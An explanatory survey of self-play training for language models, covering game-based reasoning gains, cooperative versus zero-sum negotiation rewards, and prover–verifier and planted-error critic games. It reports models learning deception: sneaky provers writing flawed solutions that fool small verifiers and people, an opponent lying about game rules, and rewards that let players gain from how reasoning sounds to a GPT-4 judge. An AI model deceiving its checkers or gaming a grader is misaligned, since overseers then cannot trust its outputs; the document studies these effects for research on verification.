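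Separate baselines therefore reduce noise without changing the average direction of training, as *GameSmith* also explains. They help more when the game is more uneven. At the win rates above, they reduce the average squared advantage by only about 6%, but if the first player won 90% of games, they would reduce it by 64%.

When trained without separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning somewhere between steps 100 and 200. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it answered with only a move, such as "bet". Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

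Liu and colleagues attribute this "thinking collapse" to noisy updates. The collapse also shows a limit of zero-sum rewards. They stop the two players from raising their rewards together, but they depend only on how the players compare, so both players can get worse together. If both stop reasoning, they still share the wins, and their average reward is still zero.

Separate baselines also become unreliable when a model plays too many games. *GameSmith* applied SPIRAL's method to 336 game variants, most of which came up only a few times during training, so each running average was based on little data. Scores peaked early, usually within 40 steps, and then fell below their starting point for most of the run.

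The paper's remedy, CRAB, combines two estimates of the expected return. The first is the average return of the other games of the same kind in the current batch. The second is a prediction from the game's rules, size and role, fitted to all earlier games. With five games of each kind per batch, the two estimates have equal weight. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. On Qwen3-4B-Base, CRAB raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 62.5 to 64.9, while SPIRAL's estimator reached 62.7.

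### Training against a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents, to test whether the opponent needs to improve along with the model. The untrained model averaged 34.0 on eight reasoning tests. Its average was 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29.6 after training against Mistral Small 3, and 43.4 after self-play on the same game.

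The model trained against Gemini raised its win rate against Gemini from zero at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit one opponent's habits instead of to reason. It also had little to learn from at first, because it lost every measured game and so always earned the same reward. In self-play, the model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so wins and losses stayed about equally common.

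The comparison supports training against an opponent that adapts. It can't show whether opposed rewards work better than cooperative ones, because all these runs used a zero-sum reward.

A steady win rate near 50% against its earlier self doesn't show that a model is improving, since a model that had stopped learning would get the same result. Games against other models are more informative. During training on all three games, the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 17.5% to 54.3% in tic-tac-toe, from 21.5% to 53.9% in Kuhn poker and from 15.6% to 33.2% in negotiation.

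Part of that improvement probably comes from learning to make valid moves. In tic-tac-toe and poker, the untrained model won less often than a player choosing moves at random. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on three games it had not trained on. Across all the games, SPIRAL training raised its average win rate against Gemini from 18.7% to 59.5%, but the instruction-tuned version of the model won 57.6% without SPIRAL training.

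### Do the games improve reasoning elsewhere?

SPIRAL's main result is that a model can get better at mathematics and science by playing simple games. Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on the eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same average, with a margin of 0.5. Fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B reached only 39.7, and doubling that data did not help. Reinforcement learning directly on mathematics problems reached 46.0, only slightly more than training on the games.

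Models that had already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 23.9 to 25.9, and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning improved from 60.4 to 61.8.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model carries over habits of reasoning from the games to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through possibilities case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the suggestion, but they don't show that the model learned the habits from the games, because reinforcement learning might instead have brought out habits the model already had.

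Two papers from 2026 reran SPIRAL and found smaller gains. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the official code to train the same model. Their published scores on the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used average 33.1 before training and 37.5 after. About half of that gain comes from Minerva Math, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. The score did not change on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC 2023.

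*GameSmith* used the same three games and the same estimator on four models, but first trained each model to imitate Qwen3-32B's play. Self-play then added 0.2 to 1.9 points.

| Run | Model | Before self-play | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 8 tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, 8 tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.1 | 37.5 | +4.4 |
| *GameSmith*, 13 tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.6 | 62.5 | +1.9 |
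| *GameSmith*, 13 tests | Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| *GameSmith*, 13 tests | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 42.7 | 42.9 | +0.2 |
| *GameSmith*, 13 tests | GLM-4-9B | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |

Neither paper refutes the original result. Feng and colleagues were comparing SPIRAL with their own method, and some of their tests have so few problems that one or two can change the score by several points. In *GameSmith*, imitation had already raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5 to 60.6, so self-play had less room to help. Still, the two papers suggest that a gain of ten points is at the upper end of what to expect, and that imitating a stronger player can provide much of the benefit.

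Feng and colleagues also criticise the reward because a win reinforces everything the winner wrote, whether that was a general method, such as calculating expected values, or a fact about one game, such as a king beating a queen. However, human raters found the SPIRAL-trained model's reasoning more abstract than the untrained model's (3.24 against 2.48 on a five-point scale), so the win-or-lose reward seems to encourage some general reasoning.

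To encourage more of it, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score the players' reasoning, and changed the advantage to:

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2ψ

The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether the reasoning develops over the game. With this change, the average on the eight tests reached 43.3.

The new reward is no longer zero-sum, because both players can earn a high ψ in the same game. Unlike the original game, it also lets a player gain from how its reasoning sounds to GPT-4. Because φ multiplies losses as well as wins, a losing player receives the full penalty if its reasoning is general but may receive none if its reasoning is specific to the game. When Feng and colleagues raised the weight on ψ from 0.2 to 0.3, the AMC score fell from 60% to 47.5%.

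Cooperative games may also help. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model through self-play on both cooperative and competitive games. When they then used it in systems where several models work together, scores on reasoning tests rose by 3.5% on average. Because the training mixed both kinds of game, that average doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What winning under the rules leaves untested

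In all the original SPAG and SPIRAL games, the rules determine the reward. A player can bluff or persuade its opponent, but its arguments don't affect how the program applies the rules. This prevents a solver from learning to write empty assurances while a grader learns to accept them.

The protection depends on the program applying the rules correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that a player could learn to exploit a bug, although they saw no significant cases of it. The risk grows when language models write the games, as they do in *GameSmith*. Its code for assigning rewards is fixed, and the model that writes a game can fill in only that game's rules. A second model, working independently, then writes the same game from its description. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the system rejects the game.

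A model trained on a game with correct rules may still be easy to beat, and mathematics test scores don't measure how well it plays against a strong opponent. The model could reason better about algebra and still have a habit in poker that a careful opponent could exploit. For instance, if it bets only when it holds the king, the opponent can fold to every bet and avoid calling when the model has the king.

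Win rates against GPT-4 or Gemini reflect only the weaknesses that those models exploit. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, but SPIRAL's win rate of 54.3% doesn't show whether the remaining games were losses or draws. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are small enough for a computer to work out the best reply to any fixed strategy, so researchers could estimate the model's exploitability directly by sampling its moves in each position. For more complex systems, such as Go programs and simulated robots, researchers have trained new opponents to find the weaknesses of a fixed policy.

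## One negotiation game under cooperative, mixed and competitive rewards

In MARSHAL, Yuan and colleagues also trained models on one game at a time. Models trained on competitive games did best in a system where models debate, while a model trained on a cooperative card game did best where models work together. But the games differed in their rules as well as their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opposition.

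*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained the same model on one game, Deal or No Deal, under three rewards.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. After negotiating in ordinary language, each player privately submits a claim. If the two claims add up exactly to the collection, the players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both score zero.

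Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and a ball at 1. The second values a book at 4, a hat at 0 and a ball at 2. If X is the first player's points and Y the second's, Liao and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

first player's reward = X + λY

second player's reward = Y + λX

With λ = 1, each player earns the total of both players' points, so the reward is cooperative. With λ = 0, each earns only its own points, and the reward is mixed because the players want different divisions but both need a deal. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum, like SPIRAL's trading game.

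| The first player takes | Cooperative (λ = 1) | Self-interested (λ = 0) | Strictly competitive (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats | 16, 16 | 6, 10 | −4, 4 |
| 2 hats, 1 ball | 15, 15 | 7, 8 | −1, 1 |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | 13, 13 | 9, 4 | 5, −5 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The pair does best if the first player takes only the hats, but a self-interested first player would insist on the balls too. Under strict competition, any unequal division gives one player a negative score, and that player would do better by preventing a deal.

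### Training on above-average games

In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. Every game produced two transcripts, one from each side. Liao and colleagues kept the transcripts with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

The untrained model reached agreement in only 6.8% of games (about 34 of 500). Its average reward was so low that almost any deal earned more, so early training mainly taught the model to complete deals.

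Liao and colleagues then tested the self-interested and cooperative models with copies of themselves and with crowd workers, who earned money for every point. The table shows results before and after training. A deal is efficient (Pareto-optimal) if neither player could score more without the other scoring less.

| | Self-interested | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
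| Best average score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Efficient deals with a copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Efficient deals with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

The gains also appeared under both rewards when the model negotiated with people. The untrained model already scored 4.6 with people in the cooperative game because they guided it towards workable deals.

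After ten rounds, though, the cooperative model reached efficient deals in only 38% of games with people, compared with 89.6% with a copy of itself. Its best score with people, 11.6, came before the tenth round. The highest possible average is 15, so at a 64% agreement rate, even perfect deals would average only about 9.6.

Message length was one cause, because cooperative dialogues grew longer during training and people sometimes didn't read the messages to the end. A copy of the model reads the whole message, so self-play put little pressure on the model to be brief. Self-interested dialogues became shorter during training.

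Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often, since the score per deal barely changed. When the self-interested model played a copy of itself, its average score divided by its agreement rate was about 5.9 points per deal before training and 6.0 after. With people, the correlation between training round and score was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across completed deals. The share of the self-interested model's messages with false or contradictory statements, such as offers of items that did not exist, also fell from 27% to 6%. Following the rules and keeping track of the items help with any partner, which may be why the gains carried over to games with people.

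A model could still get worse at playing with people while its score with a copy of itself barely changed. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the self-interested model's score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score with a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues had less success with a much smaller network. They trained it to imitate human negotiators, then used reinforcement learning to raise its own score against a fixed copy of the imitation model. Its average score against the copy rose from 5.4 to 7.1, but its average score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. They kept the copy fixed because the dialogue drifted from human language when both sides learned. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also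 uses a fixed opponent, partly to prevent two learning models from settling into a degenerate pattern.

### A private convention between competitors

The gains carried over least to other opponents under strict competition. In this version, the scores of two copies playing each other always average zero, so Liao and colleagues tracked how often the copies agreed and how well each round's model did in 100 games against GPT-4. Agreement between copies rose, but results against GPT-4 did not improve. In preliminary games with people, about 95% ended without a deal.

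The model had learned to claim the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose the players in the example agree that the first will take the hats and the second will take the book and balls. If both reverse their claims, the first submits the book and balls and the second submits the hats. The claims still add up to the collection, so the deal goes through. But if a human were the second player, both the human and the model would claim the book and balls, and both would score zero.

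The choice of training games helps explain why the players accommodated each other under a zero-sum reward. Because the average reward is zero, the usual filter would keep only the winners' transcripts. These were scarce, so Liao and colleagues also kept transcripts of deals in which the players tied. Every transcript the model learned from therefore ended in agreement. Although the rewards opposed the two players, the training examples favoured anything that helped them agree. This included reversed claims, which work as well as honest ones when both players reverse them.

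The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of zero-sum training. Liao and colleagues also point to the shortage of successful games, since a few unusual successes can strongly influence the model when it has little else to imitate.

### Why the zero-sum guarantee does not extend to other games

In theory, the strictly competitive version should produce the safest strategies, because a zero-sum equilibrium strategy guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. If the first player earns v at equilibrium, the second earns −v and can't do better by changing only its own strategy, so no such change can push the first below v. *Student of Games* (2021) adds that equilibrium strategies from different pairs are interchangeable, so players that learned them in separate training runs are still in equilibrium when they play each other.

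This argument fails when a partner's mistake can hurt both players. Under the cooperative and self-interested rewards, both players lose their points if the partner submits the wrong claim. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a minimal example. Two players each choose a or b, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing a and both choosing b are equilibria. Self-play can settle on either, but a player who learned a earns nothing with a partner who learned b. Separately trained players of the cooperative card game Hanabi can have the same problem.

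The zero-sum model did worst with new partners. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a reward but not a successful negotiation. In the strictly competitive version, a player can claim every item. If the opponent claims anything, there is no deal and both earn 0. If the opponent claims nothing, the first player wins by 10 points. This strategy never loses, so its exploitability is zero, but it almost never produces a deal. Failing to agree in 95% of games is therefore compatible with perfectly safe play.

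However, reversing claims isn't safe, because an opponent who knew the habit could offer the model every item, wait for it to claim none, and take them all. The guarantee covers only equilibrium strategies, which self-play may never reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that a single network's final checkpoint may not converge even when the average of its strategies over time does.

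The theory gives no guarantee under the other two rewards, but much of the gain carried over to play with humans. The model could already write ordinary English, and its human partners also gained from agreement. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to its copy, and that a model trained on many people's writing may behave more like a varied population of partners than a single one.

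Newer models can still form conventions that work best with their own copies. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players describe abstract figures to each other for 50 turns, without any training. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% accuracy in the first ten turns to 99% by turns 31 to 40. Pairs of people reached 93% by the end, but mixed pairs reached only about 70%. Prompting GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions reduced its messages to human length, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs.

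### Varying the conflict in newer models

Telling a model that its interests conflict with its partner's may not make it act strategically. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it. The receiver wants to choose that number, while the sender wants the receiver to choose a number higher by b. Theory predicts vaguer messages as b rises. At b = 0.12, even in the most informative equilibrium, the message reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

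The models typically reported the true number plus b, so a receiver who knew this could easily work out the true number. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged 0.815 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.183 at equilibrium. The 0.815 average excludes one model that often broke the message format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

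Training on different rewards changed behaviour much more. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through self-play to divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If they claim more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

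Giving every coin to the player who values it more earns 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each over many rounds. If both always claim everything, they average only 27.5 each. Piche and colleagues trained some models on their own points and others on the pair's total, which correspond to λ = 0 and λ = 1, and then paired them:

| Pair | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Two cooperative models | 49.9 each |
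| Two self-interested models | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative with self-interested | 17.5 for the cooperative model, 50.6 for the other |

The cooperative models earned almost the maximum with each other but lost about two-thirds of it against a self-interested partner. The self-interested models were harder to exploit but wasted almost half the available points when they played each other. Piche and colleagues did not train a strictly competitive version.

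They did test a method, Advantage Alignment, in which the weight on the partner's outcome depends on the game so far. If A₁ is the player's own advantage and A₂ its partner's, the method uses:

new advantage = A₁ + β × S × A₂

S is a recency-weighted sum of the player's earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training reinforces moves that help the partner when the player has been doing well (S is positive) and discourages them when it has been doing badly (S is negative). The effect is similar to a λ that changes sign with the partner's behaviour.

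Models trained this way averaged 41.6 when playing each other. Against self-interested models, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0, so they gave away much less than the cooperative models did. Without the added term, every run that used practice against older versions of the model ended in greedy play.

Piche and colleagues also froze a trained model and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. The opponent could not exploit the frozen model and learned to cooperate. An opponent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand beat which. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs still settled into greedy play.

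## A generator that plants errors against a critic that looks for them

Mathematical reasoning is harder to turn into a game than negotiation, where the rules determined every score. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, but it can't tell which step went wrong, and experts take a long time to label steps by hand. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Self-Play Critic, uses a game to produce the labels. One model, the sneaky generator, turns a correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and another, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the planted error, it earns 1 and the generator earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards swap.

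Chen and colleagues start both models as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and tune each copy separately. The roles can change independently, though they may still share blind spots.

### From a correct step to a verdict

One problem asks for the binary number 1011001 in base 4. A third model, the solver, splits the binary digits into pairs, turns each pair into a base-4 digit and combines the digits into 1121. This is correct, since both numbers equal 89. Chen and colleagues use this step to illustrate the game:

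1. The generator receives the problem, the earlier steps and the correct step. It chooses one of five error types, here a calculation error, and rewrites the step so that the digits combine into 11121, which equals 345.
2. The solver finishes the problem several times from each version of the step. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
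3. The critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step. It writes that the digits should combine into 1121 and concludes that the step is incorrect.
4. The critic earns 1 and the generator earns −1.

The solver's results serve as the outside check, but they measure how a step affects the solver's answer rather than whether the step is correct. A correct but confusing step would count as an error if it always led the solver to a wrong answer, and a real error would not count if the solver sometimes noticed and fixed it.

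An alteration that fails the check earns the generator −1, but the critic gains nothing, so the game is not quite zero-sum. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty for another generator by training it only on alterations that had passed the check. Only 12.1% of its alterations made the solver fail, compared with 25.4% for the normal generator after the same round and 21.5% before the game began. The mildest changes are probably the hardest to detect, so a generator rewarded only for fooling the critic can drift towards harmless changes.

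The game needs no new human labels, but both players are first trained using existing ones. These come from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labelled 800,000 reasoning steps written by GPT models. Chen and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect steps from it and had GPT-4 explain how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. The generator learned to imitate 13,000 of these examples, and the critic learned to imitate 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

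### What the critic learned in two rounds

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of human-labeled steps. Half the steps in each set were correct, and the other half contained mistakes that models had made on their own. One set, ProcessBench, draws on solutions from 12 models, and another, DeltaBench, draws on the long solutions of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The averages below give equal weight to correct and incorrect steps.

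| Percentage of steps judged correctly | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| PRM800K, errors | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| DeltaBench, errors | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |

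Average scores rise on every test, so practice on planted errors helps with natural ones. The model scored 62.8 on ProcessBench before any tuning. Imitation training added 8.0 points, and the game added another 6.9.

The averages also don't show how the critic's tendency to reject steps changed. On PRM800K, much of the first round's effect was to make it reject more steps. After that round, it caught 86.1% of errors but rejected 40.6% of correct steps, up from 32.2%. On DeltaBench, it rejected fewer steps after two rounds and caught fewer errors than before the game. Its original catch rate there was not very meaningful, because it also rejected 54.1% of correct steps. By round two it was better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, but the original critic would have been better for a user who cared mainly about missed errors.

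The critic can also guide a solver by judging each new step, and the solver rewrites a rejected step up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.0% to 54.5% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 78.0% to 83.0%. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the harder AIME 2024 competition.

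### When the critic wins too often

After the first round, the new generator won only 13.2% of its games against the new critic. When Chen and colleagues added these games to the first round's training data, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect that the critic overfitted and that it could learn little from such one-sided games.

They then played the new generator against the original critic, and the generator won 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on these games and the first round's together produced the score of 77.7%. The round-two critic is therefore the original critic trained on about twice as many examples, not the round-one critic trained further. Its lead of 0.9 points is about the size of the sampling error on ProcessBench's 3,400 steps.

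The generator also didn't keep up with the critic. Its win rate against the round-one critic was 12.1% before self-play, 13.2% after one round and 14.8% after two. A policy that plays both sides of a symmetric game always faces an equally strong opponent, but separately tuned copies can become unequal in skill, and opposed rewards don't make them equal again.

SPC's method of selecting training examples may make uneven games worse. The critic judges each planted error four times, and Chen and colleagues pair a right verdict with a wrong one on the same step. Pairing raised round-one ProcessBench accuracy from 75.0% to 76.8%. But if the critic misses an error all four times, there is no right verdict to pair. Chen and colleagues do not say whether those errors enter the training data in another way.

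The formula for mixed groups implies that errors the critic rarely catches seldom yield a pair, and errors it never catches yield none. The formula may also explain why the more even match helped. If all planted errors were equally hard, a generator that won 13.2% of the time would get mixed verdicts on 43% of its errors, while one that won 32.5% of the time would get them on 78%.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

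SPC adapts an older design, the prover–verifier game. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to play it in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover always argues that the answer to a question is "yes", and the verifier earns its reward by answering correctly. Their rewards align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in an image but could see only part of the image at a time. The prover told it where to look.

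To test the verifier, Anil and colleagues froze it and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. They compared it with a verifier whose prover had cooperated fully, arguing for the true answer every time. That verifier rejected no false claims at all. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier gets right. Only specificity makes sense here, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.)

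A cooperative prover can signal the answer, and the verifier can learn to trust the signal instead of checking the answer. A new prover can then fool the verifier just by sending the signal for "yes". This happened even though the cooperative reward depended on the true answer, which kept the pair accurate during training. The verifier became robust only when it was trained with a prover that could earn reward by deceiving it.

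The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the problem, every equilibrium has a verifier that a sound proof can convince and no false proof can fool. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims. If both choose at once, they can settle into an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

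Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to large language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted to make solutions to grade-school mathematics problems easier for people to check. A single large model plays both provers, prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should write a correct solution, and the sneaky one a solution with a subtle flaw. The verifier is a separate model, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute in the main experiments.

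Each round starts from the original weights and has two phases. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains in both roles against that verifier. Let c be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is:

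- c, if c is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one)
- −c, if c is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if c is zero or negative

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.8 and the helpful prover a reward of −0.8. A program checks whether the solution is correct by comparing its answer with the known correct answer.

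Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put giving the kind of answer the role required, right for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one, ahead of persuasiveness. It worked less well, probably because the two provers developed different styles, and a verifier can then learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of finding its mistakes. Under the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Under the alternative reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart.

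### Robust verifiers, readable solutions and lost accuracy

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Either the verifier had improved or sharing weights with the helpful prover was holding the sneaky one back. To find out which, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers that had their own weights. These also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds, so the verifiers had become more robust. Verifiers from after the first round that had a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until a later round.

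Sharing weights may still have hurt the helpful prover. Its accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest interference from the sneaky role as a possible cause.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. SPC's critic improved despite being the same size as its generator. This doesn't conflict with the first result, because SPC's critic judged one step at a time, wrote out an analysis before each verdict and had first learned from human labels.

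Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors when the prover had been trained only to reach correct answers. After the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model. The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correct answers alone.

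People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that flaws that fool a small model fool people too. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and fatigue could explain some of the decline.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report a final accuracy of 60% for the prover, compared with 80% for training on correct answers alone. They avoid this loss by separating solving from explaining. One model, the solver, learns to solve problems and then stays fixed. A second, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions, either faithfully or to support a wrong answer. When it translates faithfully, it must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A smaller verifier tries to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

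| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Splitting the jobs preserved accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. One of their examples gives reason to doubt that they would. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same working and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than before, but it leaves out the only step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

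### Later games with planted errors

Training a generator against an adversary can make its planted errors harder to find. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B to plant errors, then has five other models try to correct them. The errors were easiest to correct after reinforcement learning without an adversary, harder after training against a model that rated the errors, and hardest after a game played in dialogue with a model that tried to diagnose them.

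In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a prover solves a problem and then receives feedback from either a helpful critic or a misleading one. The researchers give both critics the same prompt so that their feedback has the same style and the prover can't learn to identify the misleading critic by its wording.

Two designs from 2026 return to a single set of weights and leave out the critic. In *Seirênes* (2026), one model solves a problem, writes a misleading hint for it and then tries to solve it again with the hint. The adversary's reward depends on how far the hint lowers the success rate. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), the model corrupts part of its own correct reasoning and has to recover from there, and its answer is checked against a known one. As in SPC, both designs measure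 damage against what the model achieves without interference. They train a solver to withstand errors, but the reward does not require it to say where the error is.

### Errors that a saboteur would not plant

SPC's generator chooses from five types of error:

- a logical error
- a calculation error
- a misunderstanding of the problem's conditions
- a wrong rule, formula or property
- a wrong approach

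The list covers most mistakes in mathematics. The larger limitation is that the generator deliberately makes a correct step wrong, whereas a model that makes a natural error usually treats the wrong step as correct.

Suppose the generator has learned that 1 is a prime number. It is unlikely to plant that claim as an error, and it might even plant the true claim that 1 is not prime instead. The solver would still reach the right answer, and the check would reject the alteration. If the critic has learned the same falsehood, a game between the two is unlikely to expose it.

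The check also excludes natural errors that the solver sometimes repairs and bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer. Before the game starts, Chen and colleagues also discard any problem that the solver fails on all four trial attempts. This makes sense, since they couldn't measure the damage from an altered step if the solver never succeeded, but the discarded problems are the ones where the solver is most likely to have a misconception of its own. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* likewise uses only problems that its model solves reliably.

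Because the generator changes one step at a time, it is also unlikely to produce errors that develop over several steps. For example, each step of a proof may be valid while the proof establishes the wrong result, or a model may reach a correct answer and then abandon it. This limitation might partly explain why the critic caught fewer errors in DeltaBench's long solutions. However, Chen and colleagues trained the critic only on short solutions, so the difference in length could also explain the result.

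The generator first learned from mistakes that GPT models had really made, so its errors are closer to natural ones than if it had worked from the list alone. The gains on all three tests show that at least some of what the critic learned in training transferred, although the averages don't show which kinds of error it learned to catch.

Planted errors worked less well in a test of self-correction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models by imitation to recognise and correct them. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks. The models handled their own errors much worse than the planted ones, even when the planted errors covered the natural ones well. Sometimes a model noticed its mistake and then repeated it. SPC may have done better because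 its critic learns from its own verdicts through reinforcement learning and because it judges another model's work.

Whether a model corrects an error can depend heavily on whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives the example of a model that leaves "the answer is 3" uncorrected in its own reply when the sum is 1 + 1, but objects when the user makes the same claim. Such a model has the knowledge to correct the error but doesn't use it, and a critic that reads each step as someone else's may avoid that failure. The benchmark separately tests simple planted errors, planted errors in longer reasoning, and genuine errors from PRM800K, so a developer can see whether success on one type carries over to another.

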